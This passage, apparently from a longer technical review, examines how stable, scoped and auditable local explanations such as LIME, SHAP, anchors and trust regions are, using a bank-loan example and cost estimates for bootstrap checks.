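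Income has a Shapley value of 0.125 because the applicant is compared with a population that includes self-employed people, for whom income matters. But she could wrongly take this figure to mean that a higher income would have lowered her score. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the inputs into regions where the same features matter and measuring importance within each region. In the example, employees and the self-employed would form separate regions.

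What the bank can conclude from instability follows from the average squared error of an estimated attribution $\hat\phi$ around the true value $\phi$:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)+\bigl(\mathbb E[\hat\phi]-\phi\bigr)^2.$$

Repeated runs reveal the variance but not the bias, which is the systematic error in the second term. A large variance proves that single runs contain error. If two runs with the same model, applicant and background data give 0.25 and 0.19 for debt, at least one of them is wrong by 0.03 or more, whatever the true value is.

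An unstable method can still be useful, because the average of many unstable runs can be accurate. A ranking may also be unstable because two features matter about equally, so Conti and colleagues warn against treating a low $k$ as proof that an explanation is unfaithful. If the bank retrained the model or changed the input between runs, both answers may be right, because the true attribution may have changed.

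Single runs can't all be accurate unless their results are stable, but stable results can still be wrong. In the earlier example of LIME with a narrow kernel, the ridge penalty produced almost the same wrong coefficient in every run.

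## How far from the input an explanation holds

An applicant who learns that debt raised her score will probably want to know how much she needs to repay. Even a stable and accurate coefficient can mislead her, because it describes the model only in a region around her input, and the bank rarely states how large that region is. The scope of an explanation is the region in which it describes the model to a stated accuracy.

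### Radius, share of customers and accuracy

The bank can measure an explanation's scope as a distance from the applicant, as the share of customers inside the region where the explanation holds, or as the largest region in which its error stays below a chosen limit. The same explanation can have a very different scope depending on the measure.

Consider again the model $f(x)=x^3-x$, with the explained input at $x=0$. A least-squares line fitted between −1 and 1 has a slope of −0.4, and its scope, measured by distance, is 1. Suppose the bank requires the line to stay within 0.1 of the model's output. The line meets this limit at distances up to 0.176 from the input, and again between 0.672 and 0.847. At the ends of the range, it is off by 0.4. In total, the line is accurate enough over 35% of the range it was fitted on.

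The share of customers this covers depends on where the applicant falls among them. If customers' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 14% of customers are within 0.176 of an applicant at the average, but only 0.16% are that close to an applicant three standard deviations above it.

The gap between how far an explanation holds and the share of customers it covers grows with the number of features. If customers are evenly spread, a box that covers half the range of one feature contains half of them, while a box that covers half the range of each of ten features contains about one in a thousand.

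### One prediction, opposite slopes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) compares choosing the region an explanation covers to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip. On a longer trip, a road that starts out northward may turn back on itself, and on a very long one the driver should ignore the compass and look for the main road.

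In a figure from Wachter and colleagues, which Watson borrows, the line fitted around one point on a curve rises, falls or is flat depending on the range it is fitted over. They suppose that a person wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that fits the curve most closely at her point predicts −10 at $x=-2.5$, where the actual score is 91.5. Two flat lines suggest that no score other than 0 is possible. Another line predicts −10 near $x=0.9$, which is a local peak of the curve. A counterfactual explanation would return $x=2.15$, which does give her a score she wants. They grant that this would not help someone who wanted to know the slope at her own point.

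Watson would plot each attribution and its standard error against the radius, and treat the explanation with caution or abandon it if they change sharply.

Such a plot is easy to make for $f(x)=x^3-x$. Let the explainer draw 1,000 copies evenly at random between $-r$ and $r$. The least-squares slope approaches the average of $x f(x)$ divided by the average of $x^2$:

$$\frac{r^4/5-r^2/3}{r^2/3}=0.6\,r^2-1.$$

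The residual is $x^3-0.6r^2x$. If the radius $r$ doubles, the residuals become eight times as large, but the copies also spread out twice as far, so the standard error of the slope only quadruples. It is about $0.0103\,r^2$.

| Radius | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.003 | −0.855 to −0.845 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.010 | −0.42 to −0.38 | 0.70 |
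| 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.017 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.041 | 1.32 to 1.48 | 0.64 |

(The last column is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the line accounts for.)

All four intervals are narrow, and they don't overlap. Increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1 changes the slope by 0.45, about 44 times the standard error at the wider radius. A bank that wanted to show that the feature doesn't matter could pick a radius of 1.29 and support its claim with a correct confidence interval.

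A bootstrap at one radius can't reveal this, because every replicate reuses copies from the same window. A plot of the residuals can give some warning, since it would clearly show a curve at a radius of 1. But at 0.5 the line fits almost perfectly, and nothing about that fit suggests that the slope changes sign at 1.29.

### A bootstrap over a grid of radii

To produce Watson's plot with intervals, the bank can extend the cached resampling procedure:

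1. Put the features on a common scale and choose a grid of radii, for example twenty values from narrow to wide.
2. Draw enough copies for every radius, run the model once on each copy, and store the copies with their outputs.
3. Fit the regression at each radius, using only the copies inside it or the kernel weights for that width.
4. Resample whole rows with replacement, and refit at every radius using the same resample. Repeat this $B$ times.
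5. For each feature, plot the attribution and its percentile interval against the radius.

Using each resample at every radius gives $B$ complete curves. The bank can then put an interval around the difference between the slopes at two radii, or around the radius at which the slope crosses zero. With 1,000 copies in the window, the interval for the cubic's crossing point would run from about 1.27 to 1.31. A 95% interval at each of twenty radii doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole curve, so the bank shouldn't search the plot for a radius with a convenient result.

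The model's output on a copy doesn't depend on the radius, so the bank can often reuse stored outputs when it changes the radius. If the copies came from a density $q(x)$ and the new region calls for a density $p(x)$, the bank weights each copy by $p(x)/q(x)$. This works only if the old sample covers the new region. Copies drawn between −2 and 2 can be reused for a radius of 0.5, but not the reverse, because a sample drawn between −0.5 and 0.5 has no copies in the rest of the wider region.

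Even a wide sample may leave too few copies in a narrow window. Suppose the bank has 5,000 copies spread evenly over a radius of 2 in every feature. With one feature, about 1,250 of them are within 0.5 of the applicant. With five features, only about five are, and with ten there are almost certainly none. For smooth kernel weights $\pi_i$, the corresponding count is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i^2}.$$

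When this number gets close to the number of coefficients, the bank has to draw new copies near the applicant and pay for the model calls.

By default, LIME records only the quartile bin of each feature in a table. All copies in the applicant's own bins therefore give the regression identical inputs, so a narrower kernel can't reveal slopes inside those bins. The bank has to run LIME on the continuous feature values to get a radius plot.

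### Choosing one width with OptiLIME

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, choose a single kernel width automatically. They argue that a wider kernel makes LIME's coefficients more stable but makes the line fit the model less well. The user sets a target for $R^2$, and the software looks for the largest kernel width that reaches it. For a target of $\tilde R^2$, the search maximises

$$\ell=\begin{cases}R^2 & \text{if } R^2\le\tilde R^2,\\ 2\tilde R^2-R^2 & \text{if } R^2>\tilde R^2,\end{cases}$$

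which peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. Each evaluation is noisy because LIME draws new copies. The software therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the whole curve from the widths tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. In a test with one feature and a target of 0.9, the search settled on a width of around 0.3.

The method assumes that $R^2$ falls steadily as the kernel widens. This held in the test, where a falling logistic curve matched the measured values of $R^2$ with an average error of 0.005. It fails for the cubic, where $R^2$ drops to zero at a radius of 1.29 and then recovers. $R^2$ equals 0.70 at a radius of 1, where the fitted slope is −0.4, and again at 2.24, where the fitted slope is +2. Both radii maximise $\ell$ for a target of 0.70, so the search could return either. No largest radius exists for that target, because $R^2$ stays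 above 0.70 beyond the second radius and rises towards 0.84. A target of 0.9 avoids the problem, since $R^2$ equals 0.9 only at a radius of 0.85.

The claim about stability depends on the number of features. Suppose the model is smooth and the explainer spreads a fixed number of copies over $d$ features. Near a typical input, the residuals shrink with $r^2$, the number of copies in the window with $r^d$ and their spread with $r$, so the standard error of a slope is proportional to

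$$r^{\,1-d/2}.$$

With 20 features, halving the radius makes the standard error 512 times as large, which supports the claim. With two features the radius makes no difference, and with one feature a smaller radius gives more stable coefficients. The coefficients stability index (CSI) still rose with the kernel width in the one-feature test, but this may be due to the flaw in its interval formula rather than to steadier coefficients.

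Visani and colleagues also explained a boosted-tree model that predicts the risk of death, trained on a health survey of 14,407 people. With the target at 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The explanation for the 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel and was less stable. Some of the difference in the effect of age may therefore be due to kernel width and not to the person's age. Visani and colleagues suggest lowering the target if the user wants more stability, but warn that the line then averages over more of the model's bends.

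### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule, so the explanation itself states where it applies. For the refused applicant, the rule might be that the model refuses anyone with debt in the top quarter and income in the lowest quarter. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced the method, and *MAnchors* (2025) gives a formal definition. The precision of a rule $r$ for a model $f$ and an explained input $x$ is

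$$\operatorname{Precision}(r)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D_x(\cdot\mid r)}\bigl[\mathbf 1[f(z)=f(x)]\bigr],$$

where $D_x(\cdot\mid r)$ is the distribution of altered copies that satisfy the rule. Precision is therefore the share of those copies that get the same prediction as the applicant. The method also measures the share of inputs that satisfy the rule, which this literature calls "coverage" (it has nothing to do with the coverage rate of an interval). It looks for the rule with the largest share among those that reach a precision threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

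The method has to estimate precision from samples. *Nothing Else Matters* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample proportion can be from the true one. Suppose 97% of the sampled copies get the same prediction and the bank wants 95% confidence that the true precision is at least 95%. For one fixed rule, the bank needs about 3,750 model calls with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 610 with a sharper bound that uses the fact that proportions close to 1 vary less. The search needs more calls because it compares many candidate rules.

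A precision of 95% is an average over artificial copies, so the exceptions could include every self-employed person who satisfies the rule. The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, not the score or the effect of any one feature. And if the model refuses 96% of all copies, a rule with no conditions passes the test, although it contains no information about the applicant.

In practice, the software may look for the shortest rule instead of the one that applies to the largest share of inputs. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software does this for text because the share can take a lot of computation to work out, or be impossible to work out without a collection of documents. Shorter rules usually apply more widely, but one strict condition, such as an income below £3,000, may apply to fewer people than two mild ones.

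Scope also shrinks as models get more complicated. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) tested anchors at the default threshold of 0.95. All the rules exceeded the threshold. They could apply to relatively large shares of the data for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a type of boosted-tree model.

### Trust regions

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) take an existing explanation and look for the largest cube around the input in which it stays accurate. They define fidelity at a point as one minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction, and require it to be at least $\theta$ at every point in the cube.

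The algorithm tests one cube at a time. If no sampled point has fidelity below $\theta$, it accepts the cube and tries a larger one. Otherwise it tries a cube halfway back to the last one it accepted. When it moves outward, it samples only the new outer part. One sampling strategy draws points evenly. Two others draw clusters, and the most adaptive one concentrates its calls around the points with the lowest fidelity so far.

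No finite sample can check every point in a cube, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If the worst fidelity in the cube is really $f^*\le\theta-\epsilon$, the chance that even sampling with $Q$ calls accepts the cube anyway is at most

$$\exp\bigl(-Q\,F(f^*+\epsilon)\bigr),$$

where $F(f^*+\epsilon)$ is the share of the sampled region with fidelity no higher than $f^*+\epsilon$. If that share is one in a thousand, 1,000 calls miss all of these points 37% of the time, but 10,000 calls miss them only about 0.005% of the time. With a share of one in a million, 10,000 calls would miss them 99% of the time.

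The bank doesn't know $F$. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, using either the lowest one or $\theta$ in place of the unknown $f^*$. The estimate may be misleading when it is most needed, because a sample that has missed a small pocket of bad points contains little information about the pocket's size.

In an artificial test with ten features, the true half-width was 0.10. With 1,000 calls per cube, the three strategies gave average half-widths of 0.085, 0.09 and 0.11 over ten runs, so the third extended the region slightly too far. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend averaging several runs or using more calls.

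If the model's output can't change by more than $\ell$ per unit of distance, the bank can get a small region without any calls. For a linear explanation with coefficients $\alpha$ that is exact at the input, and an allowed error of $\bar\theta=1-\theta$, the radius is

$$\frac{\bar\theta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert+\ell}.$$

For the cubic between −1 and 1, $\ell$ is 2, so the formula gives a radius of 0.042 for the line with slope −0.4 and an allowed error of 0.1. The true radius is 0.176, so the formula is safe but cautious. It doesn't apply to tree models, because their predictions jump from one value to another.

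On real data, LIME's trust regions were usually much wider than SHAP's, but this doesn't make LIME more accurate. In one case from a dataset on home-equity loans, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the explained input, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.75 over a wider area. In another case, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the input, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP had one. The comparison also treats SHAP's attributions as a linear function of the features, which they aren't meant to be, so a narrow region for SHAP is not evidence of an error.

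LIME explanations for other people inside a trust region resembled the original explanation more than explanations for people outside it did. On the loan data, the average overlap of the top five features was 0.85 inside the region and 0.77 outside. The difference is modest, and random variation between LIME runs probably lowers both figures.

A certified region doesn't certify the coefficients. For the cubic, the line with slope −0.4 stays within 0.1 of the model up to a distance of 0.176, but the model's best-fitting slope over that region is −0.98. In general, if an explanation stays within $\epsilon$ of the model throughout a box with half-width $w$, a coefficient can still differ from the best-fitting slope by up to

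$$\frac{1.5\,\epsilon}{w}.$$

That value is 0.85 here, so the certificate can't rule out a slope of +0.4. An applicant who plans to repay part of her debt needs to know the slope, so a small region with a loose limit on the error is of little use to her.

### Guarantee regions

A cube extends equally far in every direction, so one sensitive feature can make the whole region small. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) instead use a box with separate lower and upper limits for each feature. They call a point faithful if the explanation is close enough to the model there, and require, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of the box's volume be faithful.

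The test draws random points from the box and rejects the box if even one of them isn't faithful. If less than 99% of the volume were faithful, the chance of 459 faithful points in a row would be below

$$0.99^{459}\approx 0.0099,$$

so 459 points are enough for a single test. The algorithm may test many boxes before one passes, so it makes each successive test stricter to keep the total chance of error below 1%. Because it rejects a box after one bad point, the boxes that pass are much better than required, with about 99.99% of the volume faithful.

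Finding the largest such box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of model calls grows with the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore looks for a large box that may not be the largest. It finds an interval for each feature alone, then combines features step by step, keeping each new search within the limits already found.

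On a diabetes dataset with ten features, the typical volume of the boxes was about 25 million times that of the regions from a spherical search, for a similar number of model calls. But volume exaggerates the practical gain, because most of a ten-dimensional box may contain no real cases. In simulated data with known clusters and two features, the box for a linear explanation contained 82% of the local cluster, compared with 8% for the sphere. With ten features, the figures were 53% and 0.5%.

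The guarantee is based on the box's volume, so if most real customers in the box are crowded into 1% of it, the explanation could be wrong for all of them and the box would still meet the requirement. In these experiments, a point also counted as faithful if the model and the explanation predicted the same class, so their probabilities could be far apart.

Even so, the boxes can expose a false claim that a feature doesn't matter. Havasi and colleagues took linear explanations that gave one feature no weight and compared a model that ignored the feature with one that used it. In all five datasets, the box was much narrower along that feature for the model that used it. They had selected inputs where the explanation was wrong over most of the feature's range, so the result shows only that the method can detect large errors.

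| Method | Region | What holds inside it | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | All inputs that satisfy a rule | Same predicted class for at least a set share of copies | How the explainer generates the copies |
| Trust regions | A cube centred on the input | Fidelity above a threshold at every point, up to a margin | Whether the model calls hit the bad points |
| Guarantee regions | A box with separate limits for each feature | Explanation close to the model in 99% of the volume | Treating all points in the box as equally important |

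### Auditing with only decisions and explanations

The bank can compute all these regions because it can run its model on any input. A consumer group may have only the records applicants can show it, which contain their data, the bank's decisions and the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many such records an auditor needs to check whether the explanations match the model.

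In their setting, the model $f$ makes yes-or-no decisions about people drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The explanation for a person $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to reproduce the decisions inside it. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong,

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],$$

and the local mass is the share of all people who fall in the region,

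$$\Lambda(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. She sees $n$ randomly drawn people, along with the decision and explanation each one received, and can't choose any inputs.

An auditor can test a bank's explanation only against other people in its region. If the smallest local mass of any explanation, $\lambda$, is one in a million, an audit of 100,000 people will contain on average 0.1 other people from that explanation's region. When the audit contains no one else from the region, the auditor cannot tell from the records whether the bank invented the explanation.

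Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer that defeat it when

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{m\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1m}},\qquad m=\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2).$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, $\epsilon_1$ is the allowed relative error in the threshold $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ is the allowed error in the estimated share of bad explanations. With this many records or fewer, the auditor's estimate falls outside the allowed range at least a third of the time. The hard part of the proof is showing that weak evidence from many regions cannot add up to a good estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do this by constructing models for which a few points in a region contain no information about the explanation's accuracy.

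They also describe an audit that succeeds with a number of records of the order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The auditor splits the records into two groups and uses the people in one to test the explanations in the other. If every region contains at least 1% of people, and $\gamma$, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are all 0.1, this comes to about a million records before constants. For small tolerances, both bounds are roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$.

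The lower bound applies to the worst case, so some audits with fewer records may succeed. It is also weak unless the regions are extremely small. With the proof's constants, tolerances of 0.01, and a $\lambda$ of one in a million, it rules out only audits with up to about 130 people.

But regions can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which people lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model approves those on the inner and outer spheres and refuses those on the middle one. A linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere, valid within a ball around her, must either have a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most

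$$3^{1-d}.$$

For 10 features that is about one person in 20,000, and for 20 features it is one in 1.2 billion. For 30 features, the same constants rule out audits of up to about two billion people.

The spheres are an artificial case, and real customer data may allow larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tabular data with few features. They expect the problem to be worst for images, where an explanation that highlights pixels in one picture applies to almost no other natural picture. Their results don't apply to Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule that can be applied to other people. SHAP is still no easier to audit, because it gives a consumer group no prediction to compare with anyone else's decision.

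An auditor with free access to the model can generate points inside a region and run the model on them, instead of waiting for other applicants to fall into it. The number of calls therefore doesn't depend on $\lambda$. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 calls per region are enough to estimate the local loss to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Estimating a share of applicants to within about five percentage points takes a random sample of 385, so the audit needs roughly 400,000 calls regardless of the number of features.

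An auditor with access to the model still has to make some assumptions. The local loss is measured over real people, so if only one person in a billion falls into a region, she has to invent almost all of her test cases, and her result depends on how realistic they are. She also needs the bank to state the regions, which LIME and SHAP don't provide by default, and she has to make sure the model she queries is the one that made the decisions. She can partly check this by running previous applicants' data through it and comparing the results with the bank's records.

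## What the checks cost

The roughly 400,000 model calls in such an audit take under seven minutes if the model answers each in a millisecond, but 12 days if each answer takes 2.6 seconds, which is realistic for a language model on an ordinary computer. Because the time per call varies so much, it helps to count a check's calls before converting them to hours.

### Counting calls, fits and trainings

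Besides calling the model, LIME and KernelSHAP fit a surrogate, the small regression whose coefficients are the attributions. For $N$ predictions with $n$ calls each and $B$ replicates of every explanation, the checks add the following to the original $Nn$ calls and $N$ fits:

| Check | Extra model calls | Extra surrogate fits | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the explainer | $NnB$ | $NB$ | 0 |
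| Cached resampling | 0 | $NB$ | 0 |
| Refit bootstrap | $NnB$ | $NB$ | $B$ |

$n$ is the number of perturbed copies for LIME, and the number of coalitions times the number of background rows for KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP needs no surrogate, so a refit bootstrap with it takes $B$ trainings and $NB$ runs.

Fitting a surrogate with $d$ features to $n$ rows takes about $nd^2$ multiply-adds, nearly all of them to sum products of pairs of features. Solving the resulting equations takes only a few thousand more when there are 20 features.

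### A budget for 10,000 predictions

Let the bank explain 10,000 predictions, with 5,000 copies each, 20 features and a model that takes one millisecond per call. With 1,000 replicates, the budget is:

| Task | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations themselves | 50 million calls | 14 hours |
| Re-running the explainer | 50 billion calls | 579 days |
| Cached resampling | 10 million fits, 2 × 10¹³ multiply-adds | 33 minutes |
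| Refit bootstrap | 50 billion calls and 1,000 trainings | 579 days plus the trainings |

The 33-minute estimate is based on 10 billion multiply-adds per second, which one processor can reach with a good linear algebra library. A script that handles the fits one by one could be much slower. The bootstrap also draws 50 billion row numbers, which takes another eight minutes at 100 million per second. Memory isn't a problem, because the bank can process one prediction at a time and discard its rows afterwards.

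Feature selection makes the fits slower. If LIME chooses six of the 20 features by adding one at a time, it has to fit 105 small regressions for each replicate. Fitting all 105 from scratch takes about 3.7 times as many multiply-adds as fitting one regression on all 20 features, so the half hour becomes about two hours.

KernelSHAP at its default settings, with 100 background rows, takes 24 days to compute the 10,000 explanations, before any checks. Resampling its stored coalitions adds about 14 minutes, and resampling the background rows as well adds another three or four minutes.

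Watson warned that the bootstrap would substantially reduce the efficiency of local explanations. He is right about re-running the explainer, which multiplies the number of calls by $B$, and about a refit bootstrap with an explainer that samples. The bank could finish the 579 days of computing in six by spreading it over 100 processors, but it would still have to pay for all of it. The warning does not hold for cached resampling in this budget, because the check adds only 4% to the running time.

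That percentage depends on the price of a call. If the computer does $s$ multiply-adds per second, cached resampling adds

$$\frac{Bd^2}{s}$$

seconds for each stored row, or 40 microseconds here. It takes less time than the model calls as long as a call takes longer than that. Many tabular models are faster. Tolay ran his models on batches of 5,000 records, and prediction took about 0.8 microseconds per record with XGBoost and 5 with a random forest. At XGBoost's speed, the calls for all 10,000 explanations would take 41 seconds and cached resampling would take nearly 50 times as long. Watson would then be right about the relative slowdown, but it would amount to half an hour, and even the calls for 1,000 fresh runs would take only about 11 hours.

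A refit bootstrap needs the same number of training runs however many predictions it checks. If each run takes a minute, 1,000 runs take about 17 hours, whether the bank checks one refusal or 10,000.

Tolay's XGBoost model took 35 seconds to train on five million records, and TreeSHAP explained 5,000 predictions in 1.5 seconds. At those speeds, a refit bootstrap with a thousand refits, each explaining 10,000 predictions, would take about 10.5 hours on his computer. With his random forest, it would take 17 days, 16 of them for the explanations.

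Repeating the check over a grid of radii shows how an attribution depends on the size of the region, but it multiplies the work again. With 20 radii, re-running the explainer 1,000 times at each would take almost 32 years. If one wide sample covers all the radii, cached resampling needs no new model calls and takes about 11 hours. With 20 features, however, hardly any copies from a wide sample fall in a narrow window. The bank would probably have to draw a separate sample for each radius, which would take 11.6 days of model calls before the 11 hours of resampling.

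### How many replicates

The bootstrap standard error is a standard deviation calculated from $B$ values, so it has an error of its own. If the replicates are roughly normal, their estimated variance has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/B}$. Taking the square root halves this, which gives the standard error a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2B}}.$$

Fifty replicates are enough for 10%, and 200 for 5%.

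A percentile interval needs more, because only a few replicates lie near its ends. With 200 replicates, just five fall below the 2.5th percentile. The table compares the typical simulation error in one end of a 95% interval for normal replicates, in units of the standard error:

| Replicates | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | Percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
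| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The percentile interval needs about 3.7 times as many replicates for the same precision. With cached resampling, the bank can run 1,000 or more and keep the advantage of an asymmetric interval. When every replicate requires new calls or a new model, 50 to 200 replicates and a standard error are a sensible compromise. In the budget above, 50 fresh runs per prediction take 29 days instead of 579. *RoSHAP* cuts the number of refits from 1,000 to ten, but ten replicates are too few for a precise standard error.

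### Measured running times

A large simulation of how business researchers use SHAP and LIME produced about 1.25 million SHAP explanations, for 81 datasets with 22 models each. One SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds for some of the models and 90 for the others. Producing all the SHAP explanations took 27.6 days with 30 processes running at once, so a single process would have taken about 827 days. The published total of 35.6 days includes training the models and is almost half a day more than the sum of its parts. LIME took a tenth of a second per explanation.

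The 30-second figure is for XGBoost models. TreeSHAP explained Tolay's XGBoost model in 0.3 milliseconds per prediction, about 100,000 times faster. The data and computers were different, but a gap this large suggests that the simulation used a general-purpose version of SHAP. A bank with a tree model should choose the explainer before it considers how long a bootstrap will take.

TreeSHAP can be slow too. It took 701 seconds to compute 5,000 explanations for Tolay's random forest, 476 times as long as for XGBoost, though each was timed only once. The forest had half as many trees, but they could be 20 levels deep instead of eight. TreeSHAP works through the leaves of each tree, and deeper trees can have more leaves, so depth probably accounts for most of the difference.

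A language model has to be run in full on every altered copy of a text. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to a version of RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. Without a graphics processor, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per judgment. The paper gives SHAP's default as 500 calls to the model, which works out at about 2.6 seconds per call. Running SHAP afresh a thousand times on one judgment would take about 15 days.

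Rawal and colleagues propose a rival method that fits one additive model to the language model's existing predictions for the whole dataset. They report that 13 million of its explanations take as long as one from SHAP, but this leaves out the 1,160 seconds needed for the first explanation. Over the 101 cases in their timing comparison, the method was about 115 times as fast as SHAP. It also differs in what it measures, which is how well a feature predicts the model's output, not how the output changes when the feature does.

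*PLEX* (2025), which also promotes a faster alternative, reports 5.67 seconds for SHAP and LIME on short sentences with 256 perturbations. It says their computation grows exponentially with sentence length. That is true of exact Shapley values, but users of sampling explainers choose how many perturbed copies to run. Each copy of a longer text takes longer to run, and longer texts may need more copies for the same accuracy.

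Researchers often keep language-model explanations affordable by using very small samples. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) explains loan predictions with 21 features. Its explainer adds the features in random orders, forwards and backwards, and fills in absent features from only five background draws. This takes

$$4\times(21+1)\times5=440$$

calls per prediction, compared with an estimated 2,205 for a regression-based version of SHAP. The formula implies two random orders. A cached bootstrap of the orders would have only two results to resample, and a standard deviation from two values is close to useless.

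*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the answers of five language models. The main experiment used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model, and follow-up experiments raised the total to about 1.4 million. A bootstrap resample of 200 coalitions contains about 127 different ones on average, only slightly more than the 100 coefficients to be estimated. Resampling the cached answers would take seconds, but many of the replicates would be far more erratic than fresh runs with 200 coalitions. The large number of questions still allows a test of an adjective's average effect, which the study reports.

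Explaining larger pieces of text also saves calls. S&P 500 companies group the risks in their annual reports under an average of five headings. *Shapley in Context* (2026) treats the section under each heading as one feature, so exact Shapley values for a report with five headings need only $2^5=32$ evaluations. This removes the error from sampling coalitions, but the values apply to whole sections rather than individual sentences, and they can still vary if the language model scores the same text differently.

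### Why exact values are out of reach for some models

An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for some models without evaluating every coalition, but for others no efficient exact algorithm exists unless widely held assumptions about computation are false. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) found both kinds of model among common classifiers, even when the features are independent.

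Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis to more definitions of an absent feature in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. If the explainer replaces absent features with values from fixed background rows, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles that add up numerical outputs, where polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is hard for neural networks and for ensembles in which the trees vote on a class, even with a single background row. It can also become hard for a single tree if absent features must follow their distribution given the known ones.

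*Verified SHAP* (2026) restates the general result that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. The proofs concern worst cases and exact answers, so the bank can still enumerate every coalition of ten features, or sample coalitions and estimate the error. For a large neural network, though, the bank usually can't calculate exact values, so it needs a way to measure the sampling error.

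### Which explanations to check

The bank doesn't have to re-run every explanation to learn how often they are unstable. It can define instability in advance, for example as a standard error above 0.02 for any feature in the letter, and check a random sample. If 300 checks find no unstable explanation, the 95% upper limit $p$ for the unstable share solves

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,$$

which gives just under 1%. With 200 fresh runs for each of the 300, this takes 3.5 days in the budget above. If the sample contains six unstable explanations, the upper limit is about 3.9%.

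A limit of 1% still allows almost 100 unstable explanations among the 10,000, and the sample doesn't identify them. The limit also applies to customers as a whole, not necessarily to each group. If only 30 of the 300 are self-employed, finding no unstable explanations among them only limits the unstable share for self-employed customers to 9.5%. The bank would need to draw 300 self-employed customers to get the same 1% limit. The bank should also allow for errors in the check. If the check misses half of all unstable explanations, the limit doubles to 2%.

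Another option is to check only the decisions that people contest. A thousand fresh runs for one applicant take 83 minutes at a millisecond per call, which is a small burden compared with a wrongful refusal. But contested cases aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common instability is. An applicant who receives a plausible but unstable explanation may also have no reason to complain.

One way to reduce the work is to check only borderline decisions, which a small error could reverse. Tolay tested a similar rule for deciding which network records to explain. Explaining only those with a predicted attack probability between 0.40 and 0.60 saved over 99.5% of the work but left out almost all the true attacks. Most of the attacks the model missed weren't borderline either, because it had confidently classified them as harmless.

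To cover about 95% of the missed attacks, he had to explain every predicted attack and all other records with an attack probability above roughly 0.5 to 1%, depending on the model. This saved 15–23% of the work on test data split evenly between attacks and harmless traffic, but only 2–3% on data where about 95% of the records were attacks. A bank that checks only scores near its approval threshold would similarly overlook applicants whom the model rejects with unwarranted confidence. Such a rule doesn't reliably find unstable explanations either, since Hwang and colleagues found that these also occur with confident predictions.

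Choosing cases by the explanations themselves makes more sense. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train a network to predict the attributions in a single step, flag the cases where its prediction is likely to be poor, and make extra model calls only for those. One sign they use is disagreement between networks trained with different seeds, though this would miss errors that all the networks share. If a tenth of the 10,000 predictions get the full 5,000 calls each, those calls take 83 minutes instead of 14 hours. Training the networks takes additional computation.

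The bank could apply the same idea to its checks by running cached resampling on all 10,000 explanations and doing fresh runs only where an interval is wide or the two leading reasons are nearly tied. Fresh runs on a small random sample of the remaining cases would show how often the cached intervals are misleadingly narrow.

### False positives among 200,000 attributions

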